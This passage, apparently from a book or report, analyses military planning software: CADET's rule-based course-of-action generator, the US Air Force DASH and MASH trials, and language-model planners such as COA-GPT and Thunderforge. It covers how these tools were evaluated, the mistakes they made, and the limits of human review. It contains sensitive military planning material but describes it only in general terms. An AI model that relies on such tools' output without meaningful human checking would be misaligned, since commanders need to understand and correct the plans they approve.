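The number of possible interactions also makes human review difficult. A mission with 300 tasks has 44,850 pairs of tasks, and CADET, a military planner that expands a commander's sketch into hundreds of tasks, produces plans of about that size. A program can compare every pair of relay bookings each time the plan changes, while a person may tire or skip pairs that look routine. The program should make this comparison whenever the model contains the relay.

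An operator's time is probably better spent looking for what the model leaves out. Someone who knows how the drones communicate could notice that the relay is missing by reading the model's list of resources, without comparing any bookings.

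## CADET: expanding a commander's sketch into hundreds of tasks

An army brigade has thousands of soldiers, and its battle plan may contain hundreds of tasks that compete for the same units, roads and ammunition. US Army staff officers traditionally worked out those tasks by hand. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, could draft a complete plan in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The Carnegie Group, a software company in Pittsburgh, began developing it in 1996 with Army funding. The Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later used it in several experimental projects.

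### From a sketch to a timetable

A course of action is a candidate plan put before a commander. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) explains that it starts as a map sketch and a short written statement. The commander might use them to order a task force to attack along a certain route and destroy an enemy battalion. The commander usually prepares at least three of these outlines. In a process called wargaming, a few staff officers spend two to eight hours on each one, assigning tasks to units, choosing routes, estimating losses and predicting the enemy's response. They record the result in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time periods as columns and functions such as manoeuvre, logistics and intelligence as rows.

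The commander supplied the concept, and CADET automated the wargaming. Its input typically listed 5–50 units, the passable terrain, 2–20 high-level activities (including those expected of the enemy) and 2–20 timing constraints. The output was a matrix of up to 500 actions, with the units, routes, supplies and losses for each.

The planner worked much like a hierarchical task network planner. Each type of activity had one expansion procedure, which replaced the activity with smaller tasks suited to the situation. For example, when artillery had to lay a minefield, the procedure added a move if the guns were out of range. If they were also short of fuel, it added a refuelling stop in the half hour before the move.

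### Why the builders did not split the problem

Suppose a battalion has to seize a river crossing that the enemy will reach in 75 minutes. The direct road takes 60 minutes but is within range of enemy artillery, and a sheltered route takes 90. On the direct road, the battalion loses some vehicles but arrives first and can prepare a defence. On the sheltered route, it arrives intact but has to attack, which uses more ammunition and may need a resupply stop that delays it further. A separate routing program could not choose between the routes without being given the battalion's task on arrival, and that task depends on the route.

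Kott and colleagues concluded that planning, scheduling, routing and the estimates of losses, supplies and enemy behaviour affected one another too strongly to solve separately. CADET therefore did a little of each in turn, a method called interleaved planning:

1. It picked an activity that had high priority or little freedom in its timing.
2. It expanded the activity into smaller tasks, using the projected situation at that point in the battle to find suitable units and a route.
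3. It added the enemy's likely reaction and a counteraction.
4. It narrowed the possible times of all the linked activities.
5. When an activity was ready to schedule, it looked for a suitable unit that was free, chose the earliest time that worked, and recorded the fuel, ammunition and losses.

Each round added 10–20 activities, about 5% of the finished plan, and the next round started from the updated situation. The builders noticed that much larger or smaller rounds tended to produce worse plans. They give no figures for this and no comparison with a version that solved the problems separately, so their conclusion rests mainly on engineering experience.

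The fourth step resembles the temporal networks in MAPGEN. Suppose a unit must start seizing an area between 30 minutes and two hours before it starts securing the area. If it can start securing the area between 3:00 and 4:00, it must start seizing it between 1:00 and 3:30. If the unit isn't available to seize the area until 2:00, that range shrinks to 2:00–3:30.

The builders had planned a more sophisticated scheduler but chose simple rules because these were faster and tended to give results that were easier for users to understand. Like Perseverance's Copilot, CADET almost never reversed an earlier decision.

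Its loss estimates came from a formula based on the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. In simplified form, with *D* for the defender's strength (adjusted for terrain and posture) and *A* for the attacker's:

attacker's losses ∝ (*D*/*A*)<sup>0.41</sup>  defender's losses ∝ (*D*/*A*)<sup>−0.41</sup>

Doubling the attacking force therefore cuts the attacker's estimated loss rate by about 25% and raises the defender's by about 33%. *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2002) reports that Dupuy's original version gave results users did not expect. The team adjusted the equations and coefficients until the results matched the judgement of panels of officers. An officer who later found CADET's loss estimates plausible was thus partly agreeing with other officers, which is weaker support than agreement with records of real battles.

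The arithmetic could still reveal things officers had missed. When planning continuous drone coverage of a target, users generally underestimated the time drones spend refuelling and in maintenance. Suppose each drone can watch the target for two hours, spends an hour travelling and needs 90 minutes on the ground. A planner who ignores the time on the ground would think two drones are enough, because four hours of watching covers a three-hour cycle. The full cycle is four and a half hours, so the unit needs three. Ground and colleagues list other common errors in manual plans, such as promising support from a unit that is out of range or giving one unit too many jobs. A program that tracks every unit is well suited to catching these errors.

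### Action, reaction, counteraction

Army staffs wargame by considering an action, the enemy's reaction and their own counteraction. CADET used the same three steps. In one example, a brigade had to pass through another brigade's positions before attacking. Units are vulnerable to artillery during this manoeuvre, so if the enemy had guns within range, CADET added an enemy bombardment starting 15–30 minutes before the passage. The bombardment triggered two counteractions, locating the guns and firing back at them. CADET then checked that units were available for both and reserved time for them.

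The chain stops there. Extending it further produced too much detail without making the plan more useful, because each step is less certain than the one before. To use invented numbers, if the enemy has a 60% chance of reacting as predicted, and the counteraction then has a 60% chance of being the right one, both are right only 36% of the time.

CADET used a rule to choose the enemy's reaction, rather than searching through the enemy's options as a chess program would. The rule sometimes chose from a set of reactions according to the state of the battlefield. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might pick a reaction that would expose the enemy to a devastating counteraction. A competent enemy would avoid that reaction, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong. They expected this to be rare because experts had kept likely counteractions in mind when writing the rules.

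The builders considered an existing planner that found counteractions by looking for ways to block each action. They rejected it partly because they doubted users would be comfortable with counteractions whose origin they might not be able to see. They also rejected game-theoretic methods, which generate their own strategy and so could easily depart from the commander's.

### Finishing a plan that breaks the limits

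When CADET could not meet a constraint, it still completed the plan and highlighted the problem. Most violations involved timing, but others involved too little ammunition or too weak an attacking force. According to Ground and colleagues, CADET marked an activity as "questionable" if the plan overcommitted a unit. The officer could then edit the plan, accept the risk or change the original concept.

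MAPGEN, by contrast, prevented operators from breaking a constraint even temporarily. CADET's builders allowed violations because users often knew a way around them that was not in the software's rules, and could judge them best when they saw the whole plan. For example, a commander may decide that arriving with little ammunition is acceptable if the attack ends the battle. A violation could also show that the concept itself needed to change because rearranging its details would not fix the problem.

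This is a sensible way to handle risks an officer can accept, such as a poor ratio of forces, but some violations are impossible, such as a battalion being in two places at once. Because CADET continued planning after the first violation, later tasks could depend on something that would never happen, so an officer who accepted a highlighted entry had to check the tasks that depended on it. The highlight marked the affected activity, but neither paper describes CADET explaining which constraints had conflicted, as Crosscheck does.

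Users could also override the planner's rules. A point-and-click editor let people without programming experience add or replace activity definitions in the field, although it could not handle the most complex ones.

### Watching the plan grow

CADET could pause after every ten or so new tasks so that officers could follow the expansion and make changes. They typically used this option only a few times. Once they knew the software and trusted its conclusions, they had it expand the whole plan at once.

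MAPGEN's operators, by contrast, added a few activities at a time and rarely asked for a complete plan. They had to defend each plan at a meeting, while CADET's users were trying out a prototype. CADET's builders also considered step-by-step collaboration slow and poorly understood, so they designed the system to produce complete plans quickly for users to change by hand.

Dropping the pauses may have been reasonable, since an officer can learn how the rules work by watching a few expansions. But those expansions don't show whether the rules suit the next battle, and an officer who no longer watches each expansion has to find any mistake in the finished matrix.

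### The blind comparison

To compare CADET with human staff, its builders collected five brigade-sized attack scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the matrices that staffs had produced for them. CADET planned from the same sketches, and a retired officer changed or deleted 2–3% of the entries in its matrices. The team then prepared each of the ten plans in two styles, a handmade-looking one with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations and one that looked computer-generated.

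This gave 20 packages. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each received four at random, never two from the same scenario. They did not know how the plans were produced. They graded feasibility and completeness and compared each plan with typical Army work, which would score 5 out of 10.

| | Staff | CADET with one editor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade, both styles | 4.4 | 4.2 |
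| Mean grade, original style only | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Person-hours per plan | About 16 | About 0.4 |

CADET had the higher mean grade in two scenarios, the lower in two, and tied in one. The standard deviation was about 2, and judges sometimes disagreed sharply about the same plan.

If every judge finished, there were 36 reviews, fewer than two per package. With about 18 reviews on each side, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67, so CADET's true average could be from about 1.5 points below the staff's to 1.1 points above it. That range is too narrow because it treats the reviews as independent, although each judge graded several plans and there were only five scenarios. The test makes it unlikely that CADET's plans looked dramatically worse to experienced officers, but it cannot establish that the two sets of plans were equally good.

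The style of a matrix may have affected its score more than whether CADET or the staff wrote it. Staff plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 overall, so the versions made to look computer-generated must have averaged about 5. Changing the style of the same content apparently added about a point, five times the gap between CADET and the staff, though with so few reviews this could also be chance. Some judges disliked CADET's long matrices because they assumed officers had wasted time on the detail.

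The judges also graded the plans only on paper, and nobody ran them in a simulation. A plan could earn a good grade and still fail because of a mistake that the matrix did not show.

The time saving is much more convincing, even though the 16 hours is an estimate from people who had taken part in or observed similar exercises. The 0.4 hours leaves out the time to enter the sketch and statement, but if that took an hour, CADET would still have been more than ten times faster.

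### The ICCES experiment

In the blind comparison, one retired officer did all the editing. In an earlier experiment, a group of serving officers used CADET as part of a set of tools called ICCES (Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System). The officers drew the sketch in one program and composed the statement in another. A third program merged the two, and CADET expanded the result.

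*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes the three-day trial at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11–23 years of service, spent four hours learning the system, then split into two groups of four. The next day, one group planned an operation with ICCES and the other planned it by hand. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and received a new scenario. Each group had to produce three concepts and a detailed matrix for the best one, with no fixed time limit. The later paper by Kott and colleagues describes two teams of eight, but the original account is more reliable.

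The group using ICCES edited only 10–15% of the entries in CADET's matrix. The two groups' courses of action had similar estimated mission lengths and friendly losses, and the researchers thought the tools could shorten the wargaming by several hours.

Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity. They had time for only two rounds, could not fully match the groups, and introduced new differences by swapping the roles. A two-day experiment with eight officers could not settle whether CADET harms the creative side of command, though they write that it dispelled those concerns. The officers did draw the original concept freely, so the software did not restrict their choice of tactics at that level. But CADET's rules filled in the details, and an enemy who knew the rules might have been able to predict some of those details.

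The officers also wanted the sketch and statement to update when they changed an entry in the matrix. ICCES could not do this, so an edited plan could differ from the concept the commander had approved.

### A familiar chart that officers struggled to read

Army officers routinely use synchronization matrices, but they had trouble understanding the ones CADET produced, partly because these were unusually detailed. The researchers also suspected that a matrix works well only as shorthand for its author's thinking. A three-word entry can remind an officer of an hour-long argument about when to move the artillery, but it doesn't explain the decision to someone who wasn't there.

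A simplified matrix for the two brigades might look like this:

| | 2:00 | 2:15 | 2:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Shells the passage points | Shells the passage points | |
| Manoeuvre | 1st Brigade approaches | 1st Brigade passes through 2nd | 1st Brigade passes through 2nd |
| Intelligence | Locate enemy guns | | |
| Artillery | Fire at enemy guns | Fire at enemy guns | |

The matrix shows what should happen and when, but not why. The intelligence and artillery tasks are there only because a rule predicted the shelling. If an officer knows that the enemy guns have run out of ammunition, all three activities should be deleted, but they are in separate rows with nothing to connect them. In a matrix with hundreds of entries, they might be pages apart. Users could click on an entry to find the unit and its location, but to judge whether the task was necessary, they needed the chain of action,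 reaction and counteraction that CADET had followed when it built the plan.

Rasch and colleagues proposed animating the plan on a map. Animation would make movements and timing easier to follow, but showing guns firing would not reveal that the planner had assumed they would fire.

The synchronization matrix is still in use. In a recent staff-college wargame described by Small Wars Journal (2026), officers filled in the friendly side of the matrix, and an AI agent then judged the outcome of each turn of action, reaction and counteraction. The officers at least knew the reasons behind the friendly entries, because they had written them.

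### Agreement or incomplete review?

Rasch and colleagues took the low editing rate as a sign that officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan. At a rate of 10–15%, officers would change 30–45 entries in a 300-entry matrix and leave at least 255 alone. They may have read and approved those entries, but they may also have skipped some or read them without understanding how they fitted together.

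The officers probably agreed with much of it. They knew well the Army doctrine that CADET's rules followed, and they had no fixed deadline. Their dozens of changes also suggest that they took the review seriously. In the blind comparison, a different officer changed even less, and the plans received ordinary grades.

But the same officers had difficulty understanding the matrix, so it is hard to assume that they considered every entry they left unedited. A missing task is even harder to catch, because it has no entry to edit. The officers probably agreed with the routine entries they left alone, such as a refuelling stop, because they could judge each one on its own. It seems more likely that they missed conflicts between distant entries, because the matrix did not show how those entries were connected.

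The researchers could have separated the two explanations by planting errors, as later experiments on overreliance did. For example, they could have assigned some support to units that were out of range and counted how many of the errors officers found. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder (2002), who evaluated another military planning aid, Weasel, argued that researchers needed to understand how such tools both help and harm people's performance before anyone used them for life-and-death decisions.

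### Did CADET obscure the decisions?

*When Something Has to Give* (Schuster, 2018), a master's thesis in law at Lund University, criticised CADET's approach for obscuring how it reached decisions, which left those decisions unaccountable, and for giving up the best possible plan in exchange for speed. CADET's builders openly accepted that trade-off. They would have disputed the charge of obscurity, since they chose explicit rules and simple scheduling partly to keep the results understandable.

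Both sides have a point. A programmer could trace any entry to the rule that produced it, which no one can reliably do for a plan written by a language model. An officer with a few minutes to check a matrix of several hundred entries was much less able to do this, especially after giving up the step-by-step mode.

The difference matters for the legal judgements that concern Schuster. The rule of proportionality forbids a commander to order an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The loss estimates that Kott and colleagues describe cover the two opposing forces, not civilians. If CADET added return fire against guns beside a village, an officer would have to notice that entry, realise that it was a response to a predicted bombardment, and weigh the danger to the villagers without help from the software. Schuster argues that superiors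 have a duty to know the legal implications of their decisions and to keep control of the planning, and that the law on superior responsibility should provide minimum standards for such systems.

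## DASH: US Air Force trials of machine-made courses of action

The US Air Force began the DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials in 2025. The operators are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. In the trials, software produced ten separate courses of action in about eight seconds. CADET could draft a battle plan in about 20 seconds, but an officer then had several hundred entries to check.

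### Two weeks to build a tool

The Air Force has divided command and control into dozens of separate decisions, a scheme it calls the Transformational Model. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) puts the number at 52. Each of the 2025 trials concentrated on one of them:

| Trial | Task for the software | Development teams |
|---|---|---|
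| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the useful and permitted actions against a target, or in support of a friendly unit | Four companies, one military team |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons and other forces that could carry out a chosen action | Six companies, one military team |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Six companies, one military team |

Each trial took place in Las Vegas and lasted two weeks. The teams built their tools during that time and revised them as battle managers tried them out in a simulated battle. Canadians joined the US operators for the first and third trials, and British personnel took part in the third.

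*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article, reports that battle managers in the first trial worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they took a seventh as long to decide, on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many situations as people had alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Practice on the first scenario may account for some of the improvement, but probably not for most of the sevenfold gain in speed.

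The official account also describes machine errors as "on par with human error". If this refers to the error rate, three times as many valid solutions came with about three times as many invalid ones, and the operators had to tell them apart.

### DASH-2: fast plans with subtle mistakes

In DASH-2, the software had to find the best available way to destroy a target. The options included Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries, satellites and cyber operations, which many of the battle managers did not know well. One told DefenseScoop that they would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software can help by suggesting such options, but an operator who would not have thought of using a satellite may also be slow to notice when a plan uses one badly.

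The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the trials. He told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). By these figures, the software was 400 times as fast per plan. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations only 16 times faster. The public accounts do not explain the difference.

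Maj. Gen. Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud. Claude thought that developers could fix such problems by including the right factors, but that they had not had time to build in all the checks in two weeks.

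The official account is more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software was as accurate as people. One change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts can be true. If people and software each get 70% of their plans right, three human plans will include about one bad plan, and ten machine plans will include about three. The operator then has more bad plans to catch, even though the software is as accurate as the people. "On par" is also hard to interpret without the human error rate, which the Air Force did not publish for DASH-2.

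People and software can also make different kinds of mistake even when their error rates are equal. A tired battle manager may forget the cloud in one plan and remember it in the next, while software with no rule about cloud and infrared sensors will make the same mistake every time that situation comes up.

### Good parts, bad plan

An invented version of the infrared strike might go through these checks:

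| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the weapon destroy this kind of target? | Yes |
| Can its infrared sensor find the target in clear air? | Yes |
| Can the aircraft carry the weapon and reach the target? | Yes |
| Can the aircraft fly safely in the forecast weather? | Yes |
| Can the sensor find the target through the forecast cloud? | No |

The first four answers make the weapon, the aircraft and the weather all look acceptable. Only the last check covers the weapon and the weather together. If the software skips that check, the plan passes, much as the two drones' sub-plans passed when nothing compared their relay bookings.

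An operator who notices the cloud could switch to a weapon that steers by satellite navigation, which would not need to see through it. But that weapon would need accurate coordinates for the target, which might require a surveillance aircraft and a data link to pass them on. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that complicated tasks require this sort of combination and that finding all the parts is slow. If the operator changes only the weapon, the new plan may fail because it lacks a data link.

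### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 moved on to complete courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's solutions met that standard.

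A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks describes the standard as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. The Air Force has not published the scoring rules, the number of plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. CADET's evaluation was small, but its judges graded the plans without knowing their source.

The gap is so large that the best tool was very probably better than these operators at these problems. But the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the Air Force set up the comparison, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

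The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and the public accounts don't include scores for the others. The 48% appears to cover all the human plans. Comparing the best tool with typical people makes the gap look wider than comparing averages would.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance. Before the clock started, the winning company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Some of the tool's success therefore came from human preparation. The operators might also have done better if someone had turned their briefing into a well-organised reference sheet.

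The people were at a further disadvantage because the organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They often forgot or misremembered details from the briefing, while the best tools did not. Software would have this advantage in a war too, since war also brings stress and unfamiliar problems. But the trials do not show how the tools would compare with specialists working on the kind of mission they know best.

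The score is also little indication of whether developers had fixed the mistake with the infrared sensor. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. A tool could cope with a closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, acknowledged that weather is perhaps difficult to code for. Ohlund reported that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan can overlook cloud without containing anything invented.

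First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the trial as a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", but found the plans a good foundation and came to trust the software more. Her description is consistent with the 97%, because a workable plan can still need changes before anyone would want to use it, and she may not have been using the best tool.

None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that forces can carry out.

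### Eight seconds to generate, 50 minutes to check

Suppose that an operator needs five minutes to check a plan properly. This is an assumed figure, since the Air Force has not published review times. With the speeds from DASH-2, the totals are:

| Method | Time to generate | Time to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write three plans and a colleague checks them | 16 minutes | 15 minutes | 31 minutes |
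| Software writes ten and an operator checks them all | 8 seconds | 50 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| Software writes ten and an operator checks the top three | 8 seconds | 15 minutes | About 15 minutes |

Checking all ten machine plans takes longer than writing and checking three by hand. To finish within the 16 minutes that people needed just to write their three, the operator could spend only about a minute and a half checking each machine plan. Making the software faster would save at most eight seconds.

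Two of the DASH-2 tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking all the solutions to one problem would take about 25 hours at five minutes each.

Nobody would check every plan, and the tools ranked their recommendations so that operators could start at the top. Stopping at the first good plan can save a lot of time. An operator who judges each plan correctly would find a good one in about seven minutes on average if 70% of plans are good, and in just over five if 97% are.

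But real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the operator accepts every good plan but catches only half of the bad ones. About 18% of the accepted plans would be bad with a tool that is right 70% of the time, compared with 1.5% with a tool that is right 97% of the time. More accurate software would therefore make the operator's decisions faster and safer. Producing more plans with the same software would do neither if the operator still stops at the first acceptable one.

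These calculations assume that each plan is good or bad independently of the others. If a tool ignores cloud, the top ten plans may all use infrared weapons, and on a cloudy day they would all fail. An operator who checks three of them might be reassured to see the same choice each time.

Ranking also gives the software more influence over the decision. Ohlund distinguishes a "human in the loop", who helps to create the decision, from a "human on the loop", who makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and prioritised the options. An operator on the loop may never see a good plan if the software ranks it 40th.

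### What operators could see and change

The US Air Force planned to include explanations in DASH-2. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), it requested software that would rank possible matches, estimate how uncertain the ranking was, and "expose uncertainties, gaps, and conflicts". A tool that did this well might have warned that it had not checked the sensor against the weather.

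DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of DASH-2, reported that the software often gave reasons for its rankings and that this made battle managers more confident. The article does not describe the reasons or how the software produced them. The public accounts do not say whether the reasons reflected how the software actually made its rankings, or whether they helped anyone reject a bad plan. The trial set out to measure operators' confidence, but the experiments on bad plans have shown that confidence is a poor guide to whether people judged a plan correctly.

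In a second request for DASH-3, the US Air Force expected more courses of action than people could analyse by hand and suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join several items. A single link could connect a bomber, its weapon, a tanker and a data link, making it easier to see everything a strike depends on. The results do not show whether any team built such a display.

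There is almost no public information on how operators could edit the plans. Nguyen called the output a starting point to build from, and Maj. Gen. Claude said that people might need to add a little to make a plan viable, so operators evidently expected to change the plans. But no published account indicates whether an operator could replace one weapon, lock the rest of the plan and have the software recheck it, and none mentions contrastive questions or minimal conflicts. Raft, one of the companies in the trials, claimed "full human oversight" for its system in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions, *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, but did not describe how operators would question or edit its output.

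Operators had an unusually good way to get explanations and corrections because the developers often sat next to them. A battle manager could point out a strange recommendation, and the developer could change the code. This probably improved the tools quickly, but it also means the trials may overstate how well operators would manage alone, with only the explanation on the screen.

### Joining the tools together in 2026

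In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions from the 2025 trials in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), one tool recommends actions against a target, a second ranks the forces that could carry out each action, and a third adds the support that each pairing of force and action needs. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) adds that each simulation used three tools from different companies, connected by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

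CADET's builders had avoided dividing the decisions this way because they thought the decisions affected one another too strongly. The Air Force's sequence allows for some of these effects. If the second tool ranks a distant bomber first and the third finds no tanker to refuel it, the third can try the next match. But if the first tool proposes only bombing when jamming the target's radar would be better, the later tools cannot consider jamming. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a later tool could send a problem back to an earlier one.

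The operators' job in MASH included testing the software's reasoning and reporting its limits to the developers. They used a single interface for every company's tools, which should make it easier to learn where to look for a problem. One battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six tasks. That is about ten minutes per task, including at least some of the team's own work. This large saving is a much better indication of decision speed than the 400-fold figure, but it is one person's estimate, and the team had also had a week of practice.

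Another DASH followed in July. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. These changes are a demanding test for a planner because a plan that was lawful when the software wrote it may no longer be permitted when the operator approves it. Developers and operators could compare runs with and without the new tools in real time. The official accounts of the two 2026 trials do not include viability scores, the number of bad plans the software proposed, or the number of those that operators caught.

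## Language-model planners: COA-GPT, Thunderforge and Agent Network

A language model can give a reason for its plan in ordinary English, but unlike CADET, it has no hand-written rules to trace. The US military is trying out language models for planning, from a single river crossing to the work of its regional headquarters.

### COA-GPT: from a mission statement to orders

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a system that they built at the Army Research Laboratory around OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. It works in five steps:

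1. The commander's staff enter the mission objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. A second version, which uses GPT-4-Vision, also takes a satellite image with the units marked on it.
2. The software adds standing instructions and a few sentences of Army doctrine, then asks the model for one or more courses of action.
3. For each one, the model writes an overview, a name and one command for every friendly unit. A unit can move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
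4. The software draws the plan on a map. The commander types corrections, and the model writes a new version.
5. Once the commander approves a plan, the software simulates it and reports the results.

The commander therefore corrects and approves the plan before seeing how it performs. The paper describes no step that returns the results to the model.

The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible, worth its risks and likely to achieve the mission. In the template the model fills in, this explanation comes before the commands. Language models write from beginning to end, and GPT-4-Turbo, unlike later models, did not reason at length before answering, so it had to call the plan feasible before it had written any commands. The overview may have guided the commands, but it could not have been based on a check of them.

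### A river crossing in StarCraft II

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy followed a simple script, defending the main crossings from fixed positions while one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

For each version of the system, the model wrote five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. The game adds little randomness, so the 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50.

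A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. Without any feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert who played the mission 15 times.

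Despite that small gap in score, the human lost fewer units than COA-GPT and destroyed more of the enemy's. Unless those differences were tiny, COA-GPT must have made up the difference in points at the bridges. Seizing the objective earned nothing under the scoring the paper describes. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT from an Italian Army officer's viewpoint and warns against relying too much on numerical measures. This score illustrates the problem because it leaves out the purpose of the mission.

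COA-GPT's heavier losses may be partly because each of its units followed one command for the whole battle, while the human and the earlier AI systems could give new commands throughout.

The "human feedback" was also the same for every plan, because the researchers had written it in advance. The first message told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. The second told it to hold the northern bridge with the scout alone and send the other ground units towards the enemy artillery in two groups. Both were useful hints from people who knew the scenario, so the higher scores show that the model could follow corrections, but not that a commander could tell from one of its plans what to correct.

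### Drawing the commander's intent

In July 2026 the Army tried a newer version at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an experiment at Fort Irwin, California. Leaders at several levels of command could direct the software by drawing on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory's programme manager, Amar Marathe, said that communicating intent to machines across a scattered team was a major scientific hurdle.

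Drawing should help with some of this. A line on a map shows how far from the village to go, which "Go round the village to the north" leaves out. But the line does not record why the commander drew it. If a commander routes a column north to avoid being seen from the village and the northern track floods, the software can find another route, but it has no basis for favoring one that stays out of sight unless someone has entered that requirement.

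The laboratory published its article during the exercise. The article gives no results and does not describe how the new version explains its plans. The laboratory's next questions include how such tools change the work of planning staffs and which new skills planners will need.

### Thunderforge: agents that criticise a plan

Thunderforge is meant for much larger plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first users would be the headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The system combines Scale's AI agents (language models that carry out tasks using other software) with a platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft.

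beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that several Thunderforge agents also criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that the planners missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) had reported that the command intended to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff face a simulated enemy.

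Criticizing plans is a sensible job for a language model, because an officer can check a criticism without knowing how the model arrived at it. If an agent reports that a tanker cannot reach a bomber in time, the officer can work out the distance. An agent that finds no fault is less useful, because the plan could be sound or the agent could have missed a problem.

Public accounts give little detail about how officers review Thunderforge's output. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) refers to "careful human supervision", and The Maritime Executive reported the developers' assurance that the agents would always work under human oversight. An officer cannot tell from either phrase whether they can see the assumptions behind a recommendation, reject one of them and have the agents start again.

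Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* is slightly more specific, promising that the company's products cite their data sources and keep people "on the loop", the weaker of the two roles that the director of the Air Force trials distinguished. Citations help an officer check a fact, such as the number of ships in a port, but they do not show that the fact determined the recommendation.

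### Where "36% faster" comes from

The figure most often cited for Thunderforge is 36% faster planning, but Scale AI's advertising uses it for two different things. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that offers an eBook, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. The company's own website applies the figure to mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out from its orders what it has to do and within what limits.

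*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about the eBook, gives the fullest description of the test. An independent "leading defense research organization" reportedly found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. Neither the summary nor Scale's advertising names the organisation. Scale's publicity is so far the only source for the figure, and no details have been published of how many teams took part, what they had to analyse or who graded the work.

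A 36% reduction is plausible for mission analysis, but the claim about planning time is much bigger. If a staff spends 40 hours on a plan, ten of them on mission analysis, cutting those ten hours by 36% saves 3.6 hours, or 9% of the total.

### What planning teams found

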